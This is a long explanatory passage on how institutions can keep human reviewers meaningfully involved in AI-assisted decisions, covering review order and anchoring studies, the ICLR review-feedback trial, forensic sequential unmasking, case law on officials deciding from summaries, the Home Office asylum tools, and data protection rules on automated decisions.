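One plausible explanation is that people who know a task well can tell good advice from bad, while people who know it less well than the AI will sometimes overrule the AI when it is right. The experiments predate the models institutions are now buying. As models improve, reviewers may lower accuracy on more tasks. An institution that keeps a reviewer on those tasks will need reasons besides accuracy, such as her ability to explain the decision and answer for it.

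An institution can use this finding only if it knows whether its reviewers or its AI are more accurate on a given kind of case. A breast-screening programme can find this out through a trial such as MASAI, but a grant funder or an asylum authority seldom can.

### Four orders of work

| Order | What the reviewer sees | What the file records | Time | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | The AI's summary, score or draft, then the source record if she opens it | Her final decision | Least | She assesses the AI's reasoning instead of the case |
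| Both at once | The source record and the AI's output on one screen | Her final decision | Somewhat more | She looks where the AI points and skims the rest |
| Human first, then AI | The source record alone, then the AI's output | Her first judgment, her final one and the reason for any change | A full reading plus a comparison | She clings to her first answer, or enters a token one to unlock the AI |
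| AI as a check on the finished review | The source record alone, then comments on what she wrote | Her original review and any edits | A full reading plus optional revision | She ignores the comments |

When the AI judges first, the file can't be used to tell what the reviewer would have decided without it. If she agreed with the AI, she may have reached the same view independently or gone along with it, and the record would be the same in both cases.

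*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test of a scheme in which people and an AI supervise each other's reviews. The test used one paper that the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, had rejected in 2025. ChatGPT-5.1 wrote a detailed critique but did not rate the paper. Four researchers recruited for the study then assessed the critique and rated the paper themselves.

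The four reviewers were free to open the paper, but two never did. All four found the work easier than ordinary reviewing. They gave ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's original reviewers had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared critique may have anchored everyone near the middle of the scale.

With one paper and four people, the narrower spread could easily be due to chance. The supervisors also did some weighing of their own, since the model gave the paper an 8 based on the same critique. More important for ownership, two people rated a paper they had not read. If the paper's authors challenged those ratings, the two could defend them only by pointing to the AI's critique. Three of the four thought the scheme had improved the quality of their work. The fourth, who thought it had reduced the quality, was one of the two who had opened the paper.

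Participants in the résumé and aneurysm experiments still followed the AI when they saw its output and the source record together, so showing both at once is a weaker compromise than it seems. The reviewer will usually absorb the AI's opinion first, because she can read a score in a second but needs an hour for the file. This layout does have one advantage over a summary shown alone, because she can check a doubtful point without opening another document.

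### Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's

In human-first review, the reviewer writes down a judgment based on the source record before she sees the AI's output. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested a version of this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment in which 199 people decided how to cut the carbohydrates in pictured meals with help from a simulated AI. In one condition, participants had to answer before the AI's suggestion appeared and could then change their answer. In others, they had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it.

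Participants in these versions followed wrong suggestions less often than people who received a suggestion and an explanation straight away, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. However, participants tended to like the most protective versions least. An institution that chooses a design by asking its reviewers which they prefer may therefore pick the one with which they follow wrong suggestions most often.

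In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists identify findings in X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's second opinion. They took no longer to complete the task. That may not be true for long case files, because a radiologist looks at the whole X-ray either way, while a reviewer with a summary can skip much of a transcript.

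*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* examined why trainee radiologists changed their first answers. The trainees rated mammograms, then saw the AI's output and could revise. Their reasons for changing a rating were divided fairly evenly: the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, they trusted it more than themselves, or the reason was different or unclear. When they changed only how confident they were, it was mainly because they trusted the AI.

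Judging first did not stop these trainees from deferring to the AI. But because they had recorded a first answer and gave a reason for changing it, the researchers could tell whether a trainee had deferred or re-examined the image, which they could not have done from the final rating alone.

### What forensic science does about the order of evidence

Forensic examiners faced a similar problem before AI was involved. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The US Justice Department's inspector general later found that examiners had reasoned backwards from Mayfield's clear print and begun to find matching details in the blurred one from Madrid.

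In 2015, the cognitive neuroscientist Itiel Dror and colleagues proposed a remedy called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner first studies the mark from the crime scene alone and documents its features and how confident she is in them. She then sees the suspect's print. After that she may revise her notes within limits, but she must log each change. In 2021, Dror and Jeff Kukucka extended the method to other kinds of expert decision. They advised examiners to look at the raw evidence first and to order the rest by how relevant, objective and potentially biasing it is.

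A caseworker needs a good deal of context to understand a claim, unlike a fingerprint examiner, who can describe a mark without knowing anything about the suspect. But she can more easily do without the AI's output at first than without this context. If a summary or score draws only on the source record, it contains no evidence that she lacks, so she loses no information by reading it last. An AI that compares the case with others can add evidence, for example by finding the same bank account on several claims. She needs that evidence, but she can receive it as a plain fact, without the AI's interpretation.

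Suppose a man with a back injury claims a disability benefit, and the rules require that he cannot walk 50 metres without stopping. An institution could adapt sequential unmasking to his file as follows:

1. A clerk divides the file into the evidence (his form, medical letters and test results), other people's opinions (an assessor's recommendation and an earlier refusal) and the AI's output. The software locks everything except the evidence.
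2. The reviewer reads the evidence. For each legal requirement she records a finding, the pages that support it and how sure she is. She writes that he meets the walking test, cites his physiotherapist's letter on page 14 and marks herself fairly sure. She also enters a provisional decision, and the software saves it with the time.
3. She opens the other people's opinions. If she changes a finding, she adds a new entry with a reason and leaves the old one in place.
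4. She opens the AI's output, which recommends refusal because a hospital note on page 31 says he walks to the shop every day. She had missed that note. She goes back to page 31 and reads that he walks to the shop but rests twice on the way.
5. She keeps her finding and adds page 31 to her reasons. Had she changed her mind, she would have had to cite page 31, because the protocol does not accept the AI's recommendation as a reason.

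The AI was useful here even though its recommendation was wrong, because it led her to a page she had overlooked. If she had seen the recommendation first, she might have read page 31 as proof that the man could walk, and given less weight to the physiotherapist's letter. If he appeals, she can show what she thought at each stage and why.

The protocol is a lot of work for her, and AI could do some of the searching without judging first. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) describes a prototype for grading the answers that AI search systems give. An expert first marks passages or writes notes on what a good answer must contain. The model then rewords each note as a clear question and looks for matches across many answers. It is not allowed to add requirements of its own.

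A benefits reviewer could similarly write down the facts that would decide the claim, then have the AI find every page that mentions them. This would be less work than reading everything twice. However, Dietz built a tool but did not test whether it reduces anchoring, and the approach could miss an unusual fact because the list is written in advance.

### AI comments on a finished review

Some conferences forbid reviewers to use language models. ICLR 2025 instead ran a system that commented on reviews after people had written them. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues built the system and tested it in a randomised experiment, which they report in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025).

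A reviewer read the paper and submitted a review with scores as usual. About an hour later, a chain of five models, all versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, compared the text of the review with the paper. The system looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. If its comments passed automated tests, the reviewer received them privately and could revise the review or ignore them. The system never received the reviewer's scores and gave no verdict on the paper. Its designers told it not to add new criticisms.

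The researchers randomly selected 22,467 of 44,831 reviews for the treatment, and 18,946 of those received comments. Most of the others were good enough not to need any. Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two AI researchers compared the old and new versions of 100 revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the new version 89 times. But the team had chosen the 100 from reviews whose reviewers adopted most of the suggestions, so the figure does not represent revisions in general.

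The comments had little effect on verdicts. Average scores changed by similar amounts in both groups. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review in the treatment group and 30.8% of papers with no such review, a difference that could be due to chance. This is reassuring for a tool that was meant to improve explanations and leave decisions to people, but the experiment also provides no evidence that the decisions got better.

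The system took about a minute and cost about 50 cents per review, or roughly $11,000 for all the selected reviews. It added little to the reviewers' work because revision was optional, but it didn't save them any reading.

ICLR's system seldom pointed out reviewers' misunderstandings. To avoid false accusations, its designers let it flag one only when it could quote the passage that proved the reviewer wrong. Most of its comments were requests for more detail. In a benefits or asylum case, a misread document is the most important error to catch, so a public agency would need a check that flags misreadings more readily than ICLR's but is still reliable.

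Even a late and modest check can put the AI's words into a person's review. In one example from Thakkar and colleagues, a reviewer complained that a paper covered only one type of visual task. The system suggested two questions, and the reviewer copied them into the review word for word. The complaint was the reviewer's own, but the authors had to answer questions the AI had written.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed 51 of the ICLR reviewers and interviewed nine. In the survey, 78.4% said they had meant to revise their review and 56.9% said they had done so. The 56.9% is about twice the revision rate across the conference, so the volunteers were probably more engaged than most reviewers. Experienced reviewers were less likely to revise. Many called the comments generic, and several felt they had come too late.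 One interviewee said, "Once I've finished writing, I won't go back and revise again".

Reviewers in the survey also rated their agreement that the AI made them feel less ownership of their reviews, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7. The average was 3.94, almost exactly neutral, and Chen and colleagues found no evidence of a loss. But the answers varied widely, so some reviewers probably did feel less ownership. The survey also did not measure whether reviewers could explain and defend their judgments, which is different from feeling ownership of them.

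Wang and colleagues tried a more intrusive check on the four original reviews of their test paper. They gave ChatGPT-5.1 the text of each review without its rating and asked what rating the text supported. Its ratings were 6, 8, 6 and 8, while the reviewers had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. The reviewer who gave the 3, where the gap was largest, may have had reasons that never made it into the review, or the model may be lenient, since it never went below the human rating. Either way, a gap like this is a good reason to ask a reviewer to explain a harsh rating. An experienced conference official who saw the results of both halves of the study recommended rejecting the paper, as the conference had done.

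### What human-first review costs

The most obvious drawback of human-first review is that it takes longer. Decision-makers in the Home Office pilot would have needed the full 72 minutes per transcript, instead of 49 with the AI summary, and then more time to compare their notes with the summary. If the comparison took 10 minutes, each case would take 82 minutes, about two-thirds longer than the 49. An institution that bought the AI to clear a backlog would then work more slowly than it did before.

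Some of that time improves accuracy, because two readings of a file catch more than one does. But an institution could instead use the time to have a second person review the hardest cases, which might help more.

People may also stick to their first answer. The veterinary radiologists who judged first rejected both good and bad advice more often, and a signed, written answer is harder to abandon than a passing thought. Whether human-first review reduces errors overall depends on how often the AI is wrong.

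Take 1,000 yes-or-no decisions with some invented rates. Suppose that reviewers who see the AI first catch 30% of its errors and wrongly overrule 2% of its correct recommendations. Reviewers who go first catch 60% of its errors but wrongly overrule 8% of its correct recommendations. The final errors are the AI's mistakes that they missed plus the correct recommendations that they overruled:

| | AI first | Human first |
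|---|---|---|
| AI wrong in 100 cases | 70 + 18 = 88 errors | 40 + 72 = 112 errors |
| AI wrong in 300 cases | 210 + 14 = 224 errors | 120 + 56 = 176 errors |

Human-first review leads to fewer errors than AI-first review with the less accurate AI, but to more errors with the more accurate one, even though the reviewers catch twice as many of the AI's mistakes. At these rates, the two orders lead to the same number of errors when the AI is wrong in about one case in six. An institution would have to measure its own rates, and it might not want to count all errors equally. Wrongly refusing asylum can lead to a death, so an authority might accept several wrong grants to prevent one wrong refusal.

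This drawback is easier to reduce than the extra time. If the reviewer records how sure she is, she can change her mind later without embarrassment. Managers can help by treating a well-explained change as good work. If they count changes as mistakes, reviewers will learn to defend whatever they wrote first, or to write something too vague to need changing.

Human-first review also fails if the reviewer bases her first judgment on the AI's work. Suppose an agency hides the AI's score until she has recorded a judgment, but gives her an AI summary to judge from. The log will show that she decided before seeing the score, and an auditor might accept this as proof of independence. Yet if the summary left out the claimant's visit to the police, her judgment didn't take it into account. A rank in a list or a coloured flag in the queue can also reveal the AI's opinion before she opens the file.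 For human-first review to work, the agency has to hide all of these until she has recorded her judgment, and give her the source record.

### Where it is worth the cost

Human-first review makes most sense where a wrong decision does serious harm that is hard to undo, and where the decision depends on judgments, such as credibility or merit, that no later event will confirm or refute. Refusing asylum and removing a child from a family are both decisions of this kind. Human-first review also suits short records. Reading a two-page application before seeing its score takes a few minutes, so a recruiter or a small grant programme has little excuse for showing the score first.

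The case for having the reviewer judge first is weaker where the answer is easy to check, such as whether an applicant holds a required licence, or where the institution has good evidence that the AI is more accurate than its reviewers and will find out about the AI's mistakes in time to correct them. In these cases the reviewer can start from the AI's output and spend her time on the points it most often gets wrong. In many intermediate cases, a full first reading would take too long, but the reviewer could at least answer two or three decisive questions from the original documents before seeing the AI's recommendation.

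An institution that reserves human-first review for some of its cases should choose them by type or at random, without using the AI's recommendation. If reviewers went first only when the AI had recommended refusal, they would soon realise that being asked to go first meant the AI had recommended refusal. Eligibility reviewers at the "la Caixa" Foundation complained that knowing about the AI's flag kept them from reading neutrally, and being asked to go first could have the same effect.

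## What courts require of officials who decide from a summary

Human-first review assumes that the reviewer reads the source record. It is an old question whether the law requires this, because ministers and agency heads have long signed decisions based on staff summaries. Courts in the United States, Australia and England have had to decide when such a decision counts as the official's own. Their rulings don't bind courts in other countries and depended heavily on the wording of particular statutes, but the judges reached broadly similar answers.

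### The stockyard cases

In June 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture, Henry Wallace, signed an order capping what market agencies could charge for buying and selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The statute allowed such an order only after a "full hearing". An examiner had taken the evidence, and an acting secretary had heard the oral argument. The agencies brought fifty lawsuits, alleging that Wallace had neither heard nor read any of the evidence or argument and that he knew the case only from talking to his staff.

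The trial court struck out this allegation. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the agencies were entitled to prove it and, if they succeeded, to have the order set aside. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes compared the Secretary's duty to a judge's and wrote that "the one who decides must hear". He accepted that an examiner may take the evidence and that competent subordinates may sift and analyse it, but held that the officer who makes the decision must consider and appraise the evidence that justifies it.

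The order stated that the Secretary had given "careful consideration" to the entire record. The justices refused to treat that statement as conclusive, because otherwise an official could meet the statute's conditions "by mere assertion". The same reasoning would apply to a sign-off box in which a reviewer confirms that she has read the file.

The government argued that Wallace had simply delegated part of the work. Hughes answered that delegation would have been a different case. If the acting secretary who heard the argument had also made the order, the only question would have been whether Wallace could assign him that job. According to the agencies, however, Wallace alone took responsibility for the result, without having heard the argument.

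When the case went back to trial, Wallace said he had "dipped into" the transcript from time to time to get its drift. It ran to about 10,000 pages, with more than 1,000 pages of statistical exhibits. He also said he had taken home and read the agencies' briefs and the transcript of the oral argument, and had discussed the proposed findings with the officials who drafted them. He called the order "my own independent reactions to the findings" of those officials.

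In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an order by Agriculture Secretary Henry Wallace because the officials who drafted its 180 findings had also conducted the government's side of the case, and the market agencies subject to the order could not see or answer the findings until it was issued. Wallace had read the transcript only lightly, but the justices assumed he had understood the evidence well enough and did not find the order unlawful on that ground. It probably helped that he had relied on the agencies' own briefs as a summary, because the agencies had the most to lose from an omission.

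The dispute continued over more than half a million dollars that the agencies had paid into court. Wallace made a new order in 1939, and the agencies' lawyers questioned him at length about how he had studied the record. In 1941 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new order and ruled that he should never have been questioned. Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that nobody may question a judge in this way, and that courts owe an agency's decision-making the same respect. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Court allowed such questioning after a strong showing of bad faith, or where the official made no findings when making the decision.

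An American official must consider the evidence, but a person challenging the decision can seldom question him about whether he did. She usually has to use the documents to show that he failed to.

### Facts missing from a minister's brief

In the leading Australian case, a mining company, Peko-Wallsend, had found a rich uranium deposit on land in the Northern Territory that was under an Aboriginal land claim. The company was vague about the location during the inquiry into the claim, so the commissioner's report understated what it stood to lose. Peko then wrote to the government to correct this. After a change of government, a new minister decided to grant the land, relying on a departmental brief that did not mention the correction.

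In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs and another v Peko-Wallsend Limited and others*, the High Court ruled in 1986 that the minister's decision was invalid. The statute required him to consider the harm the grant would do to others, using the most recent information his department held. Chief Justice Harry Gibbs said that a minister cannot be expected to read every paper himself and may reasonably rely on his officials' summary. Nobody can complain if the summary leaves out something insignificant. But if the minister relies entirely on a summary that omits a material fact he has to consider, the law treats him as having failed to consider it.

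The minister may not have been careless, since he could not tell from the brief that it was incomplete. The court still attributed the omission to him, because Parliament had given the duty to him and not to the official who wrote the brief.

English judges considered this question in *National Association of Health Stores v Department of Health* (2005). The government had banned medicines containing kava-kava, a herbal remedy linked to liver damage. Retailers complained that the minister's briefing had left out the contrary view of a leading academic expert. The department argued that, in law, a minister knows whatever his officials know.

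Lord Justice Stephen Sedley rejected that argument in the Court of Appeal, which would have allowed a minister to decide a matter he knew nothing about as long as somebody in the department knew all about it. But he also held that a minister need not know everything relevant. The briefing must contain what the law requires the minister to consider, and the law did not require him to consider the expert's view, so the retailers lost.

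Both rulings stop a department from benefiting when information fails to reach the minister, even though the Australian judges treated the department's information as the minister's and the English judges did not. A department can't excuse an omission in Australia by pointing out that the minister never received the letter, or in England by pointing out that an official had read it.

### Whether the official must read the originals

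Australian judges have disagreed about how much an official must read personally. In 1994 the federal minister for Aboriginal affairs, Robert Tickner, banned construction of a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia for 25 years, to protect a place said to be sacred to Ngarrindjeri women. The statute required him to consider a report and the representations attached to it, of which there were several hundred. Some of the material was in envelopes marked for women only, and out of respect Tickner left those for a female adviser to read.

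In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), three judges of the Federal Court of Australia held that a minister's ban was invalid because he had not considered the representations about it himself. Staff could help him with the material, but he had to know its contents. Chief Justice Michael Black described considering a document as an active intellectual process directed at it. Failure to meet this description later became a standard ground of challenge in Australian migration cases.

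Nearly thirty years later, the country's highest court, the High Court of Australia, allowed much more reliance on staff. The government had cancelled a United States citizen's visa in 2019, and he sent in representations asking for it back. The immigration minister could have delegated the decision but chose to make it personally. According to the court, he read only a departmental submission and draft reasons, and none of the man's own representations. The man's lawyers argued that the minister had therefore not performed the task the statute gave him.

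The man lost his case, *Minister for Immigration v McQueen* (2024). The High Court had already held that such a decision-maker must "read, identify, understand and evaluate" the representations. It now ruled that the minister could do this by relying on an adequate and accurate summary, and that the one he had used was good enough. *Does a decision maker need to read all relevant documents*, a note by the Australian law firm Normans, points out that the judges reached this conclusion even though the minister's decision effectively meant deportation.

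The judges also repeated that a minister may adopt reasons drafted by an official, provided the reasons "actually represent why the Minister had reached his or her decision". A reviewer who signs an AI draft containing arguments she never considered would fail this test, even if her decision was correct.

*Tickner* and *McQueen* involved different statutes, which partly explains the results. *McQueen* also offers a practical alternative to inquiring into a decision-maker's mind. The court had both the summary and the original representations, so it could compare them.

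### The minutes an official spent

If an official had very little time to decide, a court can sometimes infer that the official did not consider the material. In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), the minister had personally cancelled two men's visas. The evidence showed that he had at most 43 minutes for both cases, and the files ran to hundreds of pages. He did not testify. The Full Federal Court inferred that he could not have given the merits real consideration in that time, and set both cancellations aside.

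The High Court later discouraged judges from taking this kind of scrutiny too far. *Plaintiff M1/2021 v Minister for Home Affairs* (2022) concerned a man from what is now South Sudan who feared harm if Australia returned him. An official declined to assess that fear when deciding whether to restore his visa, because the man could still raise it in a separate application for protection. A majority upheld the decision and warned that phrases such as "active intellectual process" could lead judges to rule on whether a decision was right. The majority said judges should check whether the official had understood and evaluated what the person said.

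A very short time can therefore support a finding that no real consideration took place, but a court will not set a minimum number of minutes per page. Case-management software can log when a reviewer opened a transcript, how far she scrolled and when she signed, so an institution may hold for every case the kind of evidence that was unusual in *Carrascalao*. Opening a transcript doesn't prove that anyone read it, but an institution would find it very difficult to explain a log showing that nobody had opened it.

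### Applying these rules to an AI summary

These cases suggest a workable test. An official may decide from a summary someone else prepared. But if the summary omits something the law required her to consider, and that could have affected the outcome, a court is likely to treat her as having ignored it. The decision is not saved by her good faith or by the missing information being elsewhere in the institution's files.

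In the earlier invented example, the summary of an asylum claim left out that the police had refused to take the claimant's statement. A person who fears private gunmen generally has to show that the authorities would not protect her, so the police's refusal is close to the centre of her claim. If the caseworker read only the summary and rejected the claim, she failed to consider material evidence. The omission would not matter in law if the caseworker had also read the transcript and weighed the police's refusal, or if the summary had left out only the neighbour's name.

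A shift of emphasis is harder to challenge under the test than a missing fact, because judges generally leave the weight of each fact to the decision-maker. If a summary includes every important fact but makes the threats sound minor, a claimant would have to argue that it was not an accurate account.

The analogy holds on the main point, which is who is responsible for an omission. Parliament gave the decision to an official, and her duty is the same when software writes the summary. The analogy is weaker on why courts allow summaries. Gibbs allowed ministers to use them because a minister runs a whole department and cannot read everything. The official who prepares a ministerial summary has ordinarily read the papers. An asylum caseworker does that reading for the state. If she relies on an AI summary instead, nobody has read the claimant's account from beginning to end, and none of these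 judgments approved a decision made that way.

Courts also start from some trust in officials. A civil servant who briefs a minister has usually been trained in what the statute requires, and a colleague can ask why she left something out. But an institution has to test a model to find out how often it omits material facts. A consistent weakness in a model will also recur in thousands of cases, while a careless official affects only the files she handles.

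An omission from an AI summary should be easier to prove than one from a spoken briefing, as long as the institution keeps the summary. Nobody recorded exactly what Wallace's staff told him, but a court can compare an AI summary with the transcript and see what is missing. The American rule against questioning officials about their thoughts would then be less of an obstacle. But a claimant who doesn't know that a summary exists can't ask for this comparison.

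In the UK, a person whose asylum claim the Home Office refuses can usually appeal to a tribunal, which hears her evidence and decides the claim afresh. If she wins, it hardly matters why the first official missed something. Appeals therefore protect people from bad summaries, but they may also give judges few occasions to rule on the summaries themselves.

### The 2026 legal opinion on the Home Office tools

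In a joint opinion dated 22 February 2026, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, the barristers Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson apply English public law to the Home Office's summaries of asylum interviews and its tool for searching country information. Open Rights Group commissioned the opinion to help campaigners challenge government AI through dialogue or litigation. It is advice to a client and binds nobody. The barristers worked from public information, before caseworkers began using the summaries routinely.

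They reach much the same position as the older cases. In their view, the human decision-maker must personally take relevant material into account, even if an AI tool has already processed it. They see no legal problem when a caseworker uses a summary as an aid and also considers all the source material. If she relies on the summary in place of the record, and it omits something relevant, they see a significant risk that the decision is unlawful. Based on what they knew, they did not think caseworkers had handed their decisions over to the tools.

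The barristers draw a similar distinction from human rights law, which requires the state to assess independently and rigorously whether a person would face torture or inhuman treatment on return. They conclude that letting AI determine claims could not satisfy this duty, but that using AI with proper safeguards and human review could.

The barristers place another duty on the department as a whole. English law requires a public body to take reasonable steps to inform itself before it acts, which lawyers call the *Tameside* duty after a 1976 case. The barristers argue that this duty is especially demanding in asylum cases. Before adopting the tools, the Home Office should have measured how often they are inaccurate, whether they worsen decisions, whether they are biased, and whether an alternative would save as much time. It should then keep monitoring them. A single caseworker cannot do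 any of this, so the system owner is responsible for it.

One alternative they propose is an index. The software would point the caseworker to, for example, three numbered paragraphs that mention torture, instead of writing a new account of the interview. An index can also miss a passage, but it gives her no narrative to rely on, so she has to go to the transcript to learn what the claimant said.

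They also argue that fairness gives claimants a common-law right to know that the Home Office is using AI in their cases and how, and to see the summary. They think the present secrecy is likely to be unlawful. The 1938 stockyards ruling offers some support by analogy, because the agencies won on the ground that they could not see what the government's staff had given the Secretary. But that material was findings proposed by their opponents in a contested case, and a claimant has a less obvious need to answer a summary that only condenses her own words. Her strongest argument for seeing it is probably that she can correct it more easily than anyone else.

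Parts of the opinion are less convincing. The barristers found no clear guidance telling caseworkers to consider all the source material, yet they quote a Home Office reply to a freedom-of-information request saying that the decision-maker must review the full transcript. The asylum minister repeated this to Parliament in April. The barristers also infer from the time savings that caseworkers don't have to read everything, but the savings could have other explanations.

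They also treat the pilot's 9% as the share of inaccurate summaries that could affect decisions, although specialists withdrew those summaries before use. Their argument is stronger now that the Home Office no longer checks every summary.

If caseworkers do read all the evidence, as the Home Office maintains they must, that largely answers the argument about missing facts, but not the one about fairness. The department said in response to the freedom-of-information request that it would not tell claimants about the tool because it was an additional aid and did not replace the transcript.

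### What judges may do with AI summaries

Judges, like the officials they review, now face the temptation to rely on a summary. The barristers accept that an AI summary could help a judge manage a case with years of correspondence, much of it unimportant. They reason that a judge normally holds a hearing, where the parties or their lawyers can point her to a letter the summary missed.

The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federally appointed judges, issued its first guidelines on AI in courts in 2024, stressing that judges may not delegate their decisions to a clerk or a computer program. Amy Salyzyn (2026) reports in *Summarize This?* that the council released an updated version in October 2026, a month after several Quebec courts published their own guidelines. In England and Wales, official guidance from 2023 listed summarising long texts as a potentially useful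 task for AI and told judges to take care that the summary is accurate.

Judges in UK immigration tribunals have had training on a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. The training materials encourage them to use it to generate case outlines, timelines of events, and indexes and summaries of the parties' evidence bundles. Judges may also use it to list the issues in dispute and enter them in a decision template. They must not use it for analysis, and they remain solely responsible for the judgment.

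Listing the disputed issues comes close to analysis, because the software has to select the points on which the case depends. A judge who opens a template with five issues already in it may not look for a sixth. The courts service, however, says that the tool mainly transcribes decisions that judges dictate, and that the AI doesn't contribute to analysing or balancing evidence. Tribunals have a record backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals, and judges have to deliver decisions within two weeks of a hearing, so they are under considerable pressure to start from whatever the software has prepared.

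A hearing gives the parties a chance to correct omissions, as the barristers assumed. But a lawyer will spend her limited time on the points she thinks the judge has overlooked. She can identify those points much better if she has seen the outline the judge read before the hearing.

Judges may also ask the software to check a draft decision for omissions. By then the judge has written her own view, as reviewers at ICLR had when they received comments. The check's value depends on what the software compares the draft with. *Eastern Eye* mentions summaries of the evidence and submissions. If the software uses those instead of the original documents, a fact missing from the summary would also be missing from the draft, and the software would report no omission.

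## What statutes count as human involvement

The courts that ruled on summaries applied general duties to hear or consider, from laws written without AI in mind. Newer statutes deal with automated decisions directly. Under EU, UK and Californian data protection law, the special rules on automated decisions do not apply if a person was sufficiently involved in the decision. An Arizona insurance law and the EU's AI Act instead require human involvement.

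An institution subject to data protection law benefits from claiming that a reviewer took part. How easily it can make that claim depends on whether the law specifies what the reviewer must know, read and be free to decide.

### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

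Article 22 of the GDPR does not explain what a human must do for a decision to stop being solely automated. In guidelines they endorsed in 2018, European data protection regulators expect someone with the authority and competence to change the decision to consider all the relevant data. But an institution could still argue that its software only advises and that a person decides.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), limited that argument in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender had refused a woman credit after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made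 the decisions.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit score could itself be the decision. It interpreted "decision" broadly to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. The remaining condition was a significant effect on the person. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. Because lenders drew so strongly on the score, calculating it already affected the loan applicant significantly.

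The judges also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision and the score were just a preparatory act. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank would be unable to, because a bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculated it. The woman would therefore not get the explanation she had a right to. The ruling puts the duty to explain on the company that has the information, and it prohibits such scoring unless one of the exceptions applies.

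Under this reasoning, how often reviewers override a score becomes legal evidence. Suppose a lender refuses 196 of 200 applicants with low scores and accepts 500 of 800 with high ones. Its staff overrode only 4 of the 200 low scores, or 2%. But they also refused 300 applicants with high scores, so their overall override rate is about 30% (304 of 1,000 cases), which looks like independent judgment. The German court's finding was about low scores, so an institution should calculate its override rate separately for the people its AI scores badly.

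It is unclear how closely reviewers must follow a score before they rely on it "strongly". An academic comment on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of what banks did. A score that reviewers follow in seven cases out of ten might or might not meet the threshold. It is also less certain how the ruling applies when one institution both runs the AI and makes the decision, as many employers and agencies do. The gap in explanation is smaller there because the institution can be held accountable for both steps, but the broad meaning of "decision" does not require two organisations.

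### "Meaningful" involvement in UK law

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated when it was made with "no meaningful human involvement". Under that wording, a token signature is not enough. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can specify by regulation what counts. The Data Protection Act's provisions on *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) now contain the same test for law enforcement.

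The Act also reduced the consequences of failing the test. UK law used to prohibit solely automated decisions with significant effects, with some exceptions. It now generally permits them if the institution informs the person, lets her make representations, provides human intervention and allows her to contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Erskine-Fox (2026) notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions.

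A British employer may therefore reject a job applicant who scores below a cutoff without anyone reading her application, but must have a person look at it if she objects. This right to human review helps only applicants who use it, and someone who receives a standard rejection may not suspect that the software made a mistake, even if the employer has told her that software was involved.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published its interpretation of the new law for consultation on 31 March 2026, in a draft of *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). According to *Automated decision-making*, a note by the law firm Wiggin, the draft gives "decision" a broad meaning. If the final version keeps that meaning, rejecting a candidate at the screening stage would probably be a decision in its own right. An interview panel's careful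 work on other candidates would then not count as human involvement in that rejection.

Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean* explains to employers that the ICO expects human involvement to be active and genuine. The person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. A manager who reviews a sample of rejections a month later may improve the system, but she was not involved in those decisions.

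Many employers don't meet this standard. The ICO published findings from its contact with more than 30 employers. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* (2026) reports that these employers often relied solely on recruitment tools without effective human oversight. In May, the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also cited evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

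### California's definition of a human reviewer

California's regulations describe the reviewer's task in more detail. They cover "automated decisionmaking technology", which the California Privacy Protection Agency defines as technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making. The technology substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement.

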